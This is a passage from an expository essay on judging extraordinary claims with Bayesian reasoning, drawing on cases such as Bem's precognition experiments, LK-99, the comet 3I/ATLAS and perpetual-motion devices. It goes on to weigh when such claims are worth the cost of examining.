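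The psychologists Rouder and Morey criticized the multiplication itself, because it treats each experiment as if the others had revealed nothing about the size of the effect. In their illustration, multiplying the Bayes factors from four experiments on a real effect gives 0.09, while pooling the data gives 54. After leaving out three of Bem's experiments that they considered too hard to interpret, they found a Bayes factor of about 40 for emotional pictures that weren't erotic, and no more than about 3 for neutral or erotic ones. They thought that 40 was far too little to persuade a suitably skeptical reader.

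Working backward shows what each analysis would require of a reader who ends up believing in precognition.

| Analysis | Bayes factor | Prior needed to reach 50% | Prior needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenmakers and colleagues' assumption | 0.632 | 61% | 97% |
| Rouder and Morey, emotional pictures | 40 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 3 |
| Bem and colleagues | 13,669 | 1 in 13,670 | 1 in 720 |
| Bem and colleagues, predicted direction only | about 5 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 280,000 |

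The last row comes from a remark by Bem and colleagues. They say that a reader who counts only effects in the direction Bem predicted would need a prior of $10^{-8}$ or lower to stay about 95% sure that precognition isn't real. That implies a Bayes factor of about 5 million.

A prior of 1 in 41 seems much too high, since it means expecting one in 41 claims as strange as precognition to be true. But a prior of 1 in 5 million isn't obviously too high, so on the most favorable analysis the data should have persuaded some fairly skeptical readers.

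They had good reason to hesitate, because all four rows compare precognition only with luck. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that the first experiment used five kinds of picture and only the erotic ones showed an effect. If each kind has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 23%. Bem and colleagues reply that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. Still, if there was at least a 1% chance that flexible analysis and unreported studies would produce a series like this one, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100.

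Later results suggest that the skeptics were right to worry about this. A meta-analysis of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories reported a Bayes factor of about 5 billion, enough to turn a prior of $10^{-8}$ into odds of 50 to 1 in favor. But more tightly controlled replications didn't find the effect. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, repeated two of Bem's procedures in seven experiments with 3,289 people and found no precognition. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated Bem's first experiment and found a success rate of 49.89%. Their plan was designed with help from 15 supporters and 14 opponents of Bem's interpretation, and data went straight to a public archive as participants made their guesses, so nobody could drop a bad session unnoticed.

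*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three more studies with a total of 26,483 participants. In the first, people did slightly worse than chance with erotic pictures. The second study tested for this reversed effect and found it again, with a success rate of 49.65% and a P value of 0.013. The formula $e^{z^2/2}$ gives that result a likelihood ratio of at most about 22, so it should have persuaded only people who already gave the reversed effect at least a 1 in 23 chance. In the third and largest study, the rate was 50.07%, about 28 standard errors below Bem's figure.

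The main mistake in reading the meta-analysis would have been to accept a likelihood ratio of 5 billion. A prior of $10^{-20}$ would have kept a reader skeptical despite that mistake, but a reader who allowed for flaws in the experiments could have stayed skeptical with a much higher prior.

### Allowing for one's own mistakes

Very low priors usually rest on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If $f$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, $p_1$ the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $p_2$ its probability if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is

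$$p_1\,(1-f)+p_2\,f$$

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, its overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure.

The same formula applies to extraordinary claims. Suppose a physicist's argument gives the energy device a probability of $10^{-12}$. If the argument has a $10^{-3}$ chance of being flawed, and the device would have a probability of $10^{-4}$ if it is, then

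$$10^{-12}\times 0.999+10^{-4}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-7}$$

Almost all of this comes from the second term, so lowering the argument's own figure to $10^{-40}$ would make hardly any difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises this problem about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. A physicist had said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster there was less than $10^{-40}$, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than that.

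Ord and colleagues offer rough evidence on how often arguments fail. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions catch only some serious errors, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculation separately. If each has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of failing.

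Admitting uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it, but when an argument gives a figure close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Very low probabilities are still possible even though every argument could be flawed, because, as Ord and colleagues point out, a second, independent argument helps. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will fail only one time in a million. If we give the device the same $10^{-4}$ if both fail, its probability falls to about $10^{-10}$. The conservation of energy has this kind of support, because the theory and the long record of measurements are at least partly independent.

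The hardest number to estimate is the probability of the claim if the argument against it fails. For the energy device, $10^{-4}$ is probably too high. Even if energy isn't always conserved, the hobbyist's magnets would have to exploit the exception. If the figure were $10^{-9}$ instead, allowing for a flaw in the argument would only double the original $10^{-12}$.

The method doesn't set a minimum for every probability. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about $10^{-68}$, and a mistake about how well someone shuffled wouldn't make a randomly chosen order much more likely. But anyone who gives precognition a prior of $10^{-20}$ has to defend two numbers: the chance that the case against precognition is flawed, and the probability of precognition if it is. If the first were one in a million, the second could be no more than $10^{-14}$, and it is hard to see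 what could justify a figure that low.

### Betting on scientific claims

People may choose their numbers more carefully if they can lose money by being wrong. In the 1990s, Robin Hanson proposed markets in which people would bet on scientific questions. A contract might pay \$1 if judges decide a claim is true, and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 20 cents, we can read the price as a probability of roughly 20%. Anyone who thinks that is too low can buy, and anyone who thinks it is too high can sell. Hanson hoped such markets would reward outsiders who were right, even if they couldn't persuade journals or funding agencies. Experts who bet on whether studies would replicate have predicted the results fairly well, which supports using such markets for ordinary findings.

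Markets are much less useful for very unlikely claims. Suppose a contract on the energy device sells for 2 cents and expires in a year. Someone who sells it has to set aside 98 cents to cover a possible loss, and earns 2 cents, a return of about 2%, if the device fails. If a savings account pays 4%, selling isn't worthwhile, so the price could stay at 2 cents even if every trader thought the device was worthless. A market like this can distinguish 5% from 50%, but not $10^{-4}$ from $10^{-12}$.

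In July 2023, researchers in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Laboratories and amateurs around the world tried to make it, while people traded on the outcome on several prediction sites. At the start of August, a video seemed to show a fragment partly levitating over a magnet, and a computer simulation suggested that the material's electrons might behave in a way that favors superconductivity. Some prices rose to around even odds.

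Within weeks, other laboratories had explained the results. Ordinary magnetism could explain the partial levitation, and a copper sulfide impurity could explain a sudden drop in electrical resistance. Pure crystals of the material turned out to be insulators. Prices fell to a few percent or less.

This outcome alone doesn't prove that even odds were unreasonable, since half of all claims given even odds should fail. A better criticism is that the update was probably too large. Moving from 20% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, but an ordinary magnetic fragment can look much like the one in the video, and many materials with promising simulations don't superconduct.

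With enough forecasts, we can check how good someone's probabilities are. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. For a false claim, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, one of 20% scores 0.04 and one of 1% scores 0.0001. But scores don't help much with extraordinary claims. If one forecaster gives every such claim 1 chance in 1,000 and another gives each 1 in a million, about 700 claims would have to turn out false before the evidence favored the second forecaster by even a factor of 2.

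### Loeb's probabilities for an interstellar comet

Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist, has published numbers for an extraordinary claim of his own. In July 2025, astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to enter the solar system. That month, *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb, 2025) considered whether it might be artificial, but called a natural object "by far the most likely outcome". By October, Loeb put the probability that it did not have "a fully natural origin" at 30 to 40%, according to Futurism's *Alien Space Cowboys*.

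Part of the case rested on coincidences in the object's path. Space Weather Archive's *Is Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Tech?* (2025) reports that the path lies within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit (a chance of less than 0.2%) and passes fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter (a chance of about 0.005%).

We can work backward from these figures to the prior they require. Even if an alien spacecraft were certain to travel near the plane of Earth's orbit, the 0.2% chance that a natural object would do so gives a likelihood ratio of only 500. Reaching 35% on that evidence alone would require a prior of about 1 in 930 that an object like this is artificial. For the approach to three planets, the ratio is at most 20,000, so reaching 35% would require a prior of at least about 1 in 37,000. Astronomers had seen only two earlier interstellar objects and hadn't established that either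 was artificial, so the record didn't support priors this high.

The coincidences are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers picked them out after seeing the path. If they would have remarked on any of 50 independent features, and an ordinary comet has a 0.2% chance of showing each one, there was about a 10% chance that an ordinary comet would show at least one.

A published probability is useful only if readers know exactly which event it describes, and it isn't always clear what Loeb's numbers refer to. He also ranks interstellar objects on a scale from 0, for natural icy rocks, to 10, for alien technology, and gave 3I/ATLAS a 4. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) explains that the ranks express how much further testing an object deserves, not the probability that it is artificial. IBTimes UK reports that Loeb kept the rank at 4 while calling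 the object most likely a natural comet. But Futurism quotes him comparing the situation to "a 40 percent chance for an accident while crossing the street", which makes it easy to read the rank as a 40% probability.

Later observations favored a comet. The same paper says astronomers have established cometary activity and found an unusual mix of isotopes that fits formation in a cold, distant environment. In June 2026, *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) and *Our latest interstellar visitor has no signs of alien tech, scientists say* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that a search for signs of technology had found none.

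The failed search is fairly weak evidence, because an alien object might not transmit anything. If half of such objects would produce a signal that the search could detect, finding none only halves the odds. The cometary activity is much stronger evidence. If only one alien object in 100 would look so much like a comet, that activity alone would lower a probability of 35% to about 0.5%. Some of this evidence was already available in October, and it seems to have been given too little weight in a figure of 30 to 40%.

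### Whether a belief has to be a single number

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person needs a single probability for a claim, and in 2010 James Joyce defended using a range instead. Suppose a person knows that one coin is fair and that another is bent in some unknown way. If they had to choose a single number, they would probably give heads 50% for both coins, although they know much more about the first. On Joyce's view, a set of probabilities can represent this difference, and a precise number for the second coin would be more specific than the evidence supports.

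Adam Elga argued the same year that rational probabilities must be single numbers. His argument uses two bets. Applied to LK-99, the first loses \$10 if the material is a superconductor and wins \$15 if it isn't. The second wins \$15 if it is and loses \$10 if it isn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain \$5.

If the probability is $p$, the average gain in dollars is $15-25p$ from the first bet and $25p-10$ from the second. The first is worth taking if $p$ is below 60%, and the second if $p$ is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. But for someone whose range runs from 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some points in the range and not at others. They seem free to turn down both and miss a certain \$5.

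One reply is that this person, when offered the second bet, should take into account having refused the first. Elga finds this unsatisfactory because refusing the first bet changes neither the second bet's payoffs nor the evidence about LK-99. His argument shows that people who use ranges need a policy for making decisions, but not that the evidence supports any particular number. Someone could therefore report a range and still choose one figure within it before considering any bets.

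The dispute hardly matters for the energy device, since nobody would offer bets at odds of a billion to one, but it would have mattered to someone trading on the LK-99 claim in its first week.

Someone who uses a range still needs to defend its endpoints. Evidence multiplies the odds at both ends by the same factor, so a likelihood ratio of 1,000 moves a range of $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-6}$ up to about $10^{-17}$ to $10^{-3}$, which is still fourteen powers of ten wide. A range from 0 to 1 never narrows, because no evidence can move either end.

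## A full assessment, and when a claim is worth examining

We can now work out starting probabilities for the energy device and for a less extreme claim, that a named material is a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The second claim must specify ordinary pressure because some superconductors already work at room temperature, but only under extremely high pressure (Posch, 2026, *Superconducting Temperature Record Set At Ambient Pressure*).

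In the table, the device has an intrinsic plausibility of $10^{-7}$, which allows for a mistake in the argument against it, and the material has an intrinsic plausibility of $10^{-3}$. The likelihood ratio is 3 for an announcement from an unpublished outsider, 10 for one from an eminent scientist in another field, and 100 for one from an established specialist.

| Claimant | Likelihood ratio | Device that breaks energy conservation | Room-temperature superconductor |
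|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished outsider | 3 | 3 in 10 million | 0.3% |
| Eminent scientist from another field | 10 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Established specialist | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |

Replacing the outsider with the specialist multiplies the odds of either claim by 33, while replacing the device with the superconductor multiplies the odds by about 10,000. The starting probability therefore depends far more on the claim's own plausibility than on the claimant's credentials.

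The three ratios are illustrative and probably exaggerate the effect of credentials. Among professional scientists, 5,000 extra citations multiplied the odds of replication by 1.28 at most, and even a record of 18 successful replications out of 20 multiplied them by only about 6. But the table uses a factor of 10 between two professionals. The best defense of such a large gap is that a specialist knows the usual mistakes in the field, because fame alone wouldn't justify it. Nobody has measured the gap between specialists and outsiders.

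### Changing the inputs tenfold

Both inputs are uncertain, so the next table shows the effect of raising and lowering them by a factor of ten. The ratio never goes below 1, because announcing a claim rarely makes it less likely to be true.

| Claim and claimant | Both inputs lower | Table value | One input higher | Both inputs higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, outsider | 1 in 100 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 in a million | 3 in 100,000 |
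| Device, other field | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Device, specialist | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Material, outsider | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |
| Material, other field | 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Material, specialist | 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The device almost certainly doesn't work, whoever announces it and whichever column we use. The outsider's material claim is also more likely false than true in every column. But the specialist's material claim could be anywhere from very unlikely to very likely, so we should treat 9% as a rough guess.

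### Earlier superconductors that failed

We can check the 9% against the record of earlier announcements. *Is it an Unidentified Superconducting Object (USO)?* (2017) quotes a 1997 lecture in which the materials chemist Robert Cava wrote of an "almost countless number" of false alarms over the previous decade. Those reports covered new superconductors of many kinds. Of the claims to have reached room temperature, "none has survived scrutiny", according to the South China Morning Post's *What are superconductors and why are scientists sceptical about the LK-99 ‘breakthrough’?*.

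Nobody seems to have published a count of specialists' claims of room-temperature superconductivity at ordinary pressure, so we will suppose there have been 50, all of them wrong. If each had a 9% chance of being right, all 50 would fail less than 1% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next claim a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%. This figure already includes the effect of the announcement, so we can compare it directly with the 9%.

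An intrinsic plausibility of $10^{-3}$ gives 2% only if the specialist's ratio is about 20. Alternatively, the ratio of 100 could be right and the intrinsic plausibility five times too high, since we can check only their product against the count. Some of the 50 would have been hasty reports of a dip in resistance, so a carefully documented claim should start with higher odds. A figure between 2% and 9% seems reasonable.

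A specialist's record can also lower the ratio. In March 2023, *Nature* published a paper by the physicist Ranga Dias and colleagues claiming that a lutetium compound superconducted at room temperature and fairly low pressure. Quanta Magazine's *Room-Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* reports that some scientists were cautious because of earlier misconduct allegations against the group, which Dias denied. *Nature* had already retracted the group's 2020 paper on another such material. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, independent experiments couldn't confirm the new claim, and *Nature* retracted that paper too. Someone who had lowered the ratio from 100 to 10 because of the first retraction would have started at 1% instead of 9%.

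### Belief and attention

A claim that is probably false can still be worth checking. In *Anyone with the medical knowledge to evaluate an extraordinary claim?*, the person who asked for help agreed that the amateur's theory of disease was very unlikely to be right, but thought a cost-benefit analysis justified asking. Another participant, who largely shared that view of the theory's chances, replied that the amateur was too obviously a crackpot to be worth an expert's time.

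An examination is worth its cost when

$$p \times s \times V > C$$

Here $p$ is the starting probability, $s$ is the chance that the check would confirm the claim if it is true, $V$ is the value of knowing, and $C$ is the cost of the check. If the medical theory has a probability of one in ten million, an expert has a 50% chance of recognizing that it is right, and knowing this would be worth \$1 billion, the check is worth \$50, which would pay for a few minutes of the expert's time but not an afternoon.

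The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who noticed that scientists have far more hypotheses than they can test. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) quotes a reading of Peirce on which a hypothesis deserves high priority if testing it would be easy, interesting and informative. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, adds up the value of every possible result, each weighted by its probability, and subtracts the cost. This sum includes the value of showing that a claim is false, which the simple rule leaves out. If a convincing refutation would stop ten laboratories from spending \$5,000 each on the same material, it is worth up to \$50,000.

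Fischer warns that these sums are rarely exact, because knowledge and money have no common unit and nobody can list every possible result in advance. But the framework still allows some comparisons. For example, if two checks would teach us the same amount, we should do the cheaper one. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) also distinguishes whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is the best use of limited resources, so a check can satisfy the inequality even when another project deserves the resources more.

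The philosopher Jamie Shaw is more pessimistic. According to Fischer, Shaw argues that when research has no practical deadline, we should treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed. Shaw cites studies in which reviewers' scores predicted success to some degree over periods shorter than five years, but not over longer ones. This evidence is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions between respectable proposals, but it gives us little reason to treat the energy device and the superconductor as equally likely when their odds differ by a factor of 10,000.

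### Two materials at 0.3%

Suppose an outsider names a material that anyone with a furnace can make. A laboratory can make and test it for \$5,000, and has a 50% chance of succeeding if the claim is true, because the recipe may leave something out. If learning that it works is worth \$10 million, the check is worth

$$0.003\times 0.5\times \$10{,}000{,}000=\$15{,}000$$

The laboratory should go ahead, even though it will almost certainly find nothing.

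Now suppose another outsider says that a material will superconduct at ordinary pressure, but only if it is first made under enormous pressure. Inside Science reports that researchers doing such work squeeze microscopic samples between diamonds, which often crack, and may heat them with lasers for hours. The samples are then hard to test. If the attempt costs \$300,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing the truth, it is worth only \$3,000. Only the first outsider's claim is therefore worth examining, even though the two materials are equally likely to work.

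Passing a cheap test can also justify a more expensive one. If a false claim would pass the \$5,000 test 1% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.3% to 13%. A further test with a 50% chance of revealing the truth would then be worth up to \$650,000.

Each independent failed attempt roughly halves the probability, so a second attempt is worth \$7,500 and a third only \$3,750, which is less than it costs. If the discovery were worth \$1 billion, the first nine attempts would be worthwhile.

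LK-99 was close to this example. All About Circuits, an electronics website, reports that making it took common elements and three rounds of mixing and heating, and that at least a dozen groups were soon trying. That many attempts was reasonable even though the claim was probably false, because the material was cheap to make and would have been extremely valuable, and the groups started before they could learn of one another's failures.

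### When the prize is enormous

For the energy device, the rule has the strange implication that engineers should test every such machine they hear about. Suppose a working one would be worth \$10 trillion, and an engineer could test the outsider's machine for \$1,000 with a 90% chance of recognizing that it works. If the probability that it works is 3 in 10 million, the test is worth \$2.7 million.

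Part of the mistake is using the value of the device itself for $V$, which should be the value of learning the truth from this test. An inventor with a working machine could disconnect their house from the grid and sell the surplus, so the world would soon find out anyway. If the machine worked and the test brought the discovery forward by a month, the gain would be about \$33 billion at an interest rate of 4% a year. That gives the test an expected value of about \$9,000, which is still more than it costs.

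The probability is also a problem, because the $10^{-7}$ came almost entirely from a guess about how likely the device is to work if the argument against it is flawed. With the more realistic of the two earlier guesses, the probability falls to about $2\times10^{-12}$, and the test is worth less than a dollar. The device almost certainly doesn't work under either guess, but the choice between them reverses the decision about whether to test it. When the prize is large enough, that decision depends on the number we know least about.

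It is safer to have the inventor run the first test. Joseph Newman, an American inventor, applied for a patent on a machine that supposedly put out more energy than it took in. The Patent Office's appeals board turned him down in 1982. *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes the board's reason: "Such a machine is impossible." The board added that if the machine did work, Newman could feed some of its output back into the input, and it would run forever with no outside source of energy. An examiner can ask for that demonstration before agreeing to visit. Most inventors of such machines will fail it before anyone else has spent time or money on the claim. An inventor who seems to pass could still be hiding a battery, but an apparent pass is a much better reason to send an engineer than the claim alone.

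Newman went to court, and under court orders, engineers at the National Bureau of Standards tested his machine between March and June 1986. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) published the results in *Report of tests on Joseph Newman's device*. According to Invention & Technology, a history magazine, the machine turned direct current from 116 nine-volt batteries into alternating current with an efficiency of 27 to 67 percent. Newman called the results part of "a conspiracy against me". The test was useful to the court, which ruled against him in 1988, but a negative result is little use to people who have already decided to reject it.

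### Who should look

If a thousand physicists get the same message from an inventor and each spends an hour on it, they will use a thousand hours to learn what one of them could have found out alone. The rule therefore applies to the whole community, and each physicist can reasonably delete the message as long as someone looks at it. The philosophers Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, whose work Fischer discusses, similarly describe research obligations as requiring some scientists with the right abilities, but not all of them, to pursue an important question.

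The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientists who refuse to examine implausible claims. In his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*, he argues that a paper must first be plausible, because "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would otherwise swamp the journals. He says editors must often reject a paper merely because its conclusions seem unsound in light of current knowledge.

Polanyi's example shows that excellent credentials may not be enough to make a claim worth examining. In June 1947 the Royal Society published experiments by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished fellow. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms hitting a metal wire could each give it up to a hundred electron volts of energy. Two hydrogen atoms release only about 4.5 electron volts when they join into a molecule, so the result would have been revolutionary. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments,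 but none believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring them.

Polanyi admits that scientific opinion will sometimes suppress good work, but says that "these risks have to be taken". According to Mars Hill Audio, scientists long rejected his own theory of adsorption, the way gases stick to solid surfaces. His argument is more impressive because he defended the system anyway, but one example of a strange result that came to nothing doesn't show how often physicists miss something by dismissing such results.

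The best answer to Polanyi is that someone should be free to test what everyone else ignores. He partly gives this answer himself, because he thinks science works best when scientists choose their own problems. They will disagree about how likely a claim is and how much it would matter, so a few may find it worth testing when most don't. But he also says that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception, and that it is hard even to begin an experiment that others consider unsound. A shortage of journal pages justifies an editor in rejecting a paper, but it is no reason to stop a scientist who has the equipment and wants to spend a week on the question.

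The astronomer Harlow Shapley refused to read Velikovsky's manuscript, yet told a colleague that its conclusions were "pretty obviously based on incompetent data", according to The Harvard Crimson (1977). Refusing was reasonable, since the Earth can't stop and restart as Velikovsky described. But a low starting probability only entitled Shapley to call the conclusions very unlikely, and he would have had to read the manuscript to judge its data.

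Other scientists went further and threatened to boycott Macmillan's textbooks until it gave up the book, as the historian Steven Shapin describes in the London Review of Books. Shapin argues that science would accomplish nothing if scientists carefully considered every apparently crazy idea. They could have avoided that work by ignoring Velikovsky. The campaign instead took effort, made him look persecuted and was meant to stop other people from judging the book for themselves. Einstein thought the book was crazy, but he called pressure on a publisher to suppress it "an evil thing to do".

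Another solution is to make examining such claims somebody's job. In the 1980s, American inventors could send their ideas to a program that the National Bureau of Standards ran with the Department of Energy, described in the bureau's *Energy Related Inventions Program* (1987). The program's engineers already had the equipment and knew the usual mistakes, so they could check a claim with much less time and expense than a university physicist.

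### How outsiders get a record

People with too many claims to check often look first at those from authors they recognize. This makes sense for each reader, because the specialist's material is 30 times as likely to work as the outsider's. But the best credential is a record of confirmed claims, and an author can't build one unless someone checks their claims.

Moderators screen submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where physicists post papers before journals publish them. They rejected slightly less than 1% of physics papers outright in the year to June 2015, according to *Automating the Horae* (2016). Moderators said they would accept papers from familiar authors whose conclusions they doubted, if the authors took part in the field's debates. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013), which is highly critical of this screening, says that papers kept off the server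 get "scant dissemination". We can learn little from the 1% rate about how outsiders are treated, because they may account for most of the rejections or may never submit anything.

Filtering by credentials can also keep laboratories from discovering their mistakes. Suppose outsiders announce 1,000 materials that are cheap to test, and laboratories test none of them because they believe the likelihood ratio is 3. The laboratories miss about three real superconductors if they are right, and about 29 if the true ratio is 30. Either way, they see no successes by outsiders and may take this as proof that outsiders are never right.

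Testing a random sample of the materials would help estimate the ratio. If laboratories tested 100 of the 1,000 materials, and the tests were reliable, they would have a 26% chance of finding at least one superconductor if the ratio is 3, and a 95% chance if it is 30. Finding none would favor the lower ratio by a factor of about 14. The sample has to be random because laboratories that choose the most professional-looking proposals will learn only about outsiders who resemble insiders. At \$5,000 each, the tests would cost \$500,000, but they would improve later decisions about whom to ignore and give any outsider whose material worked a track record.
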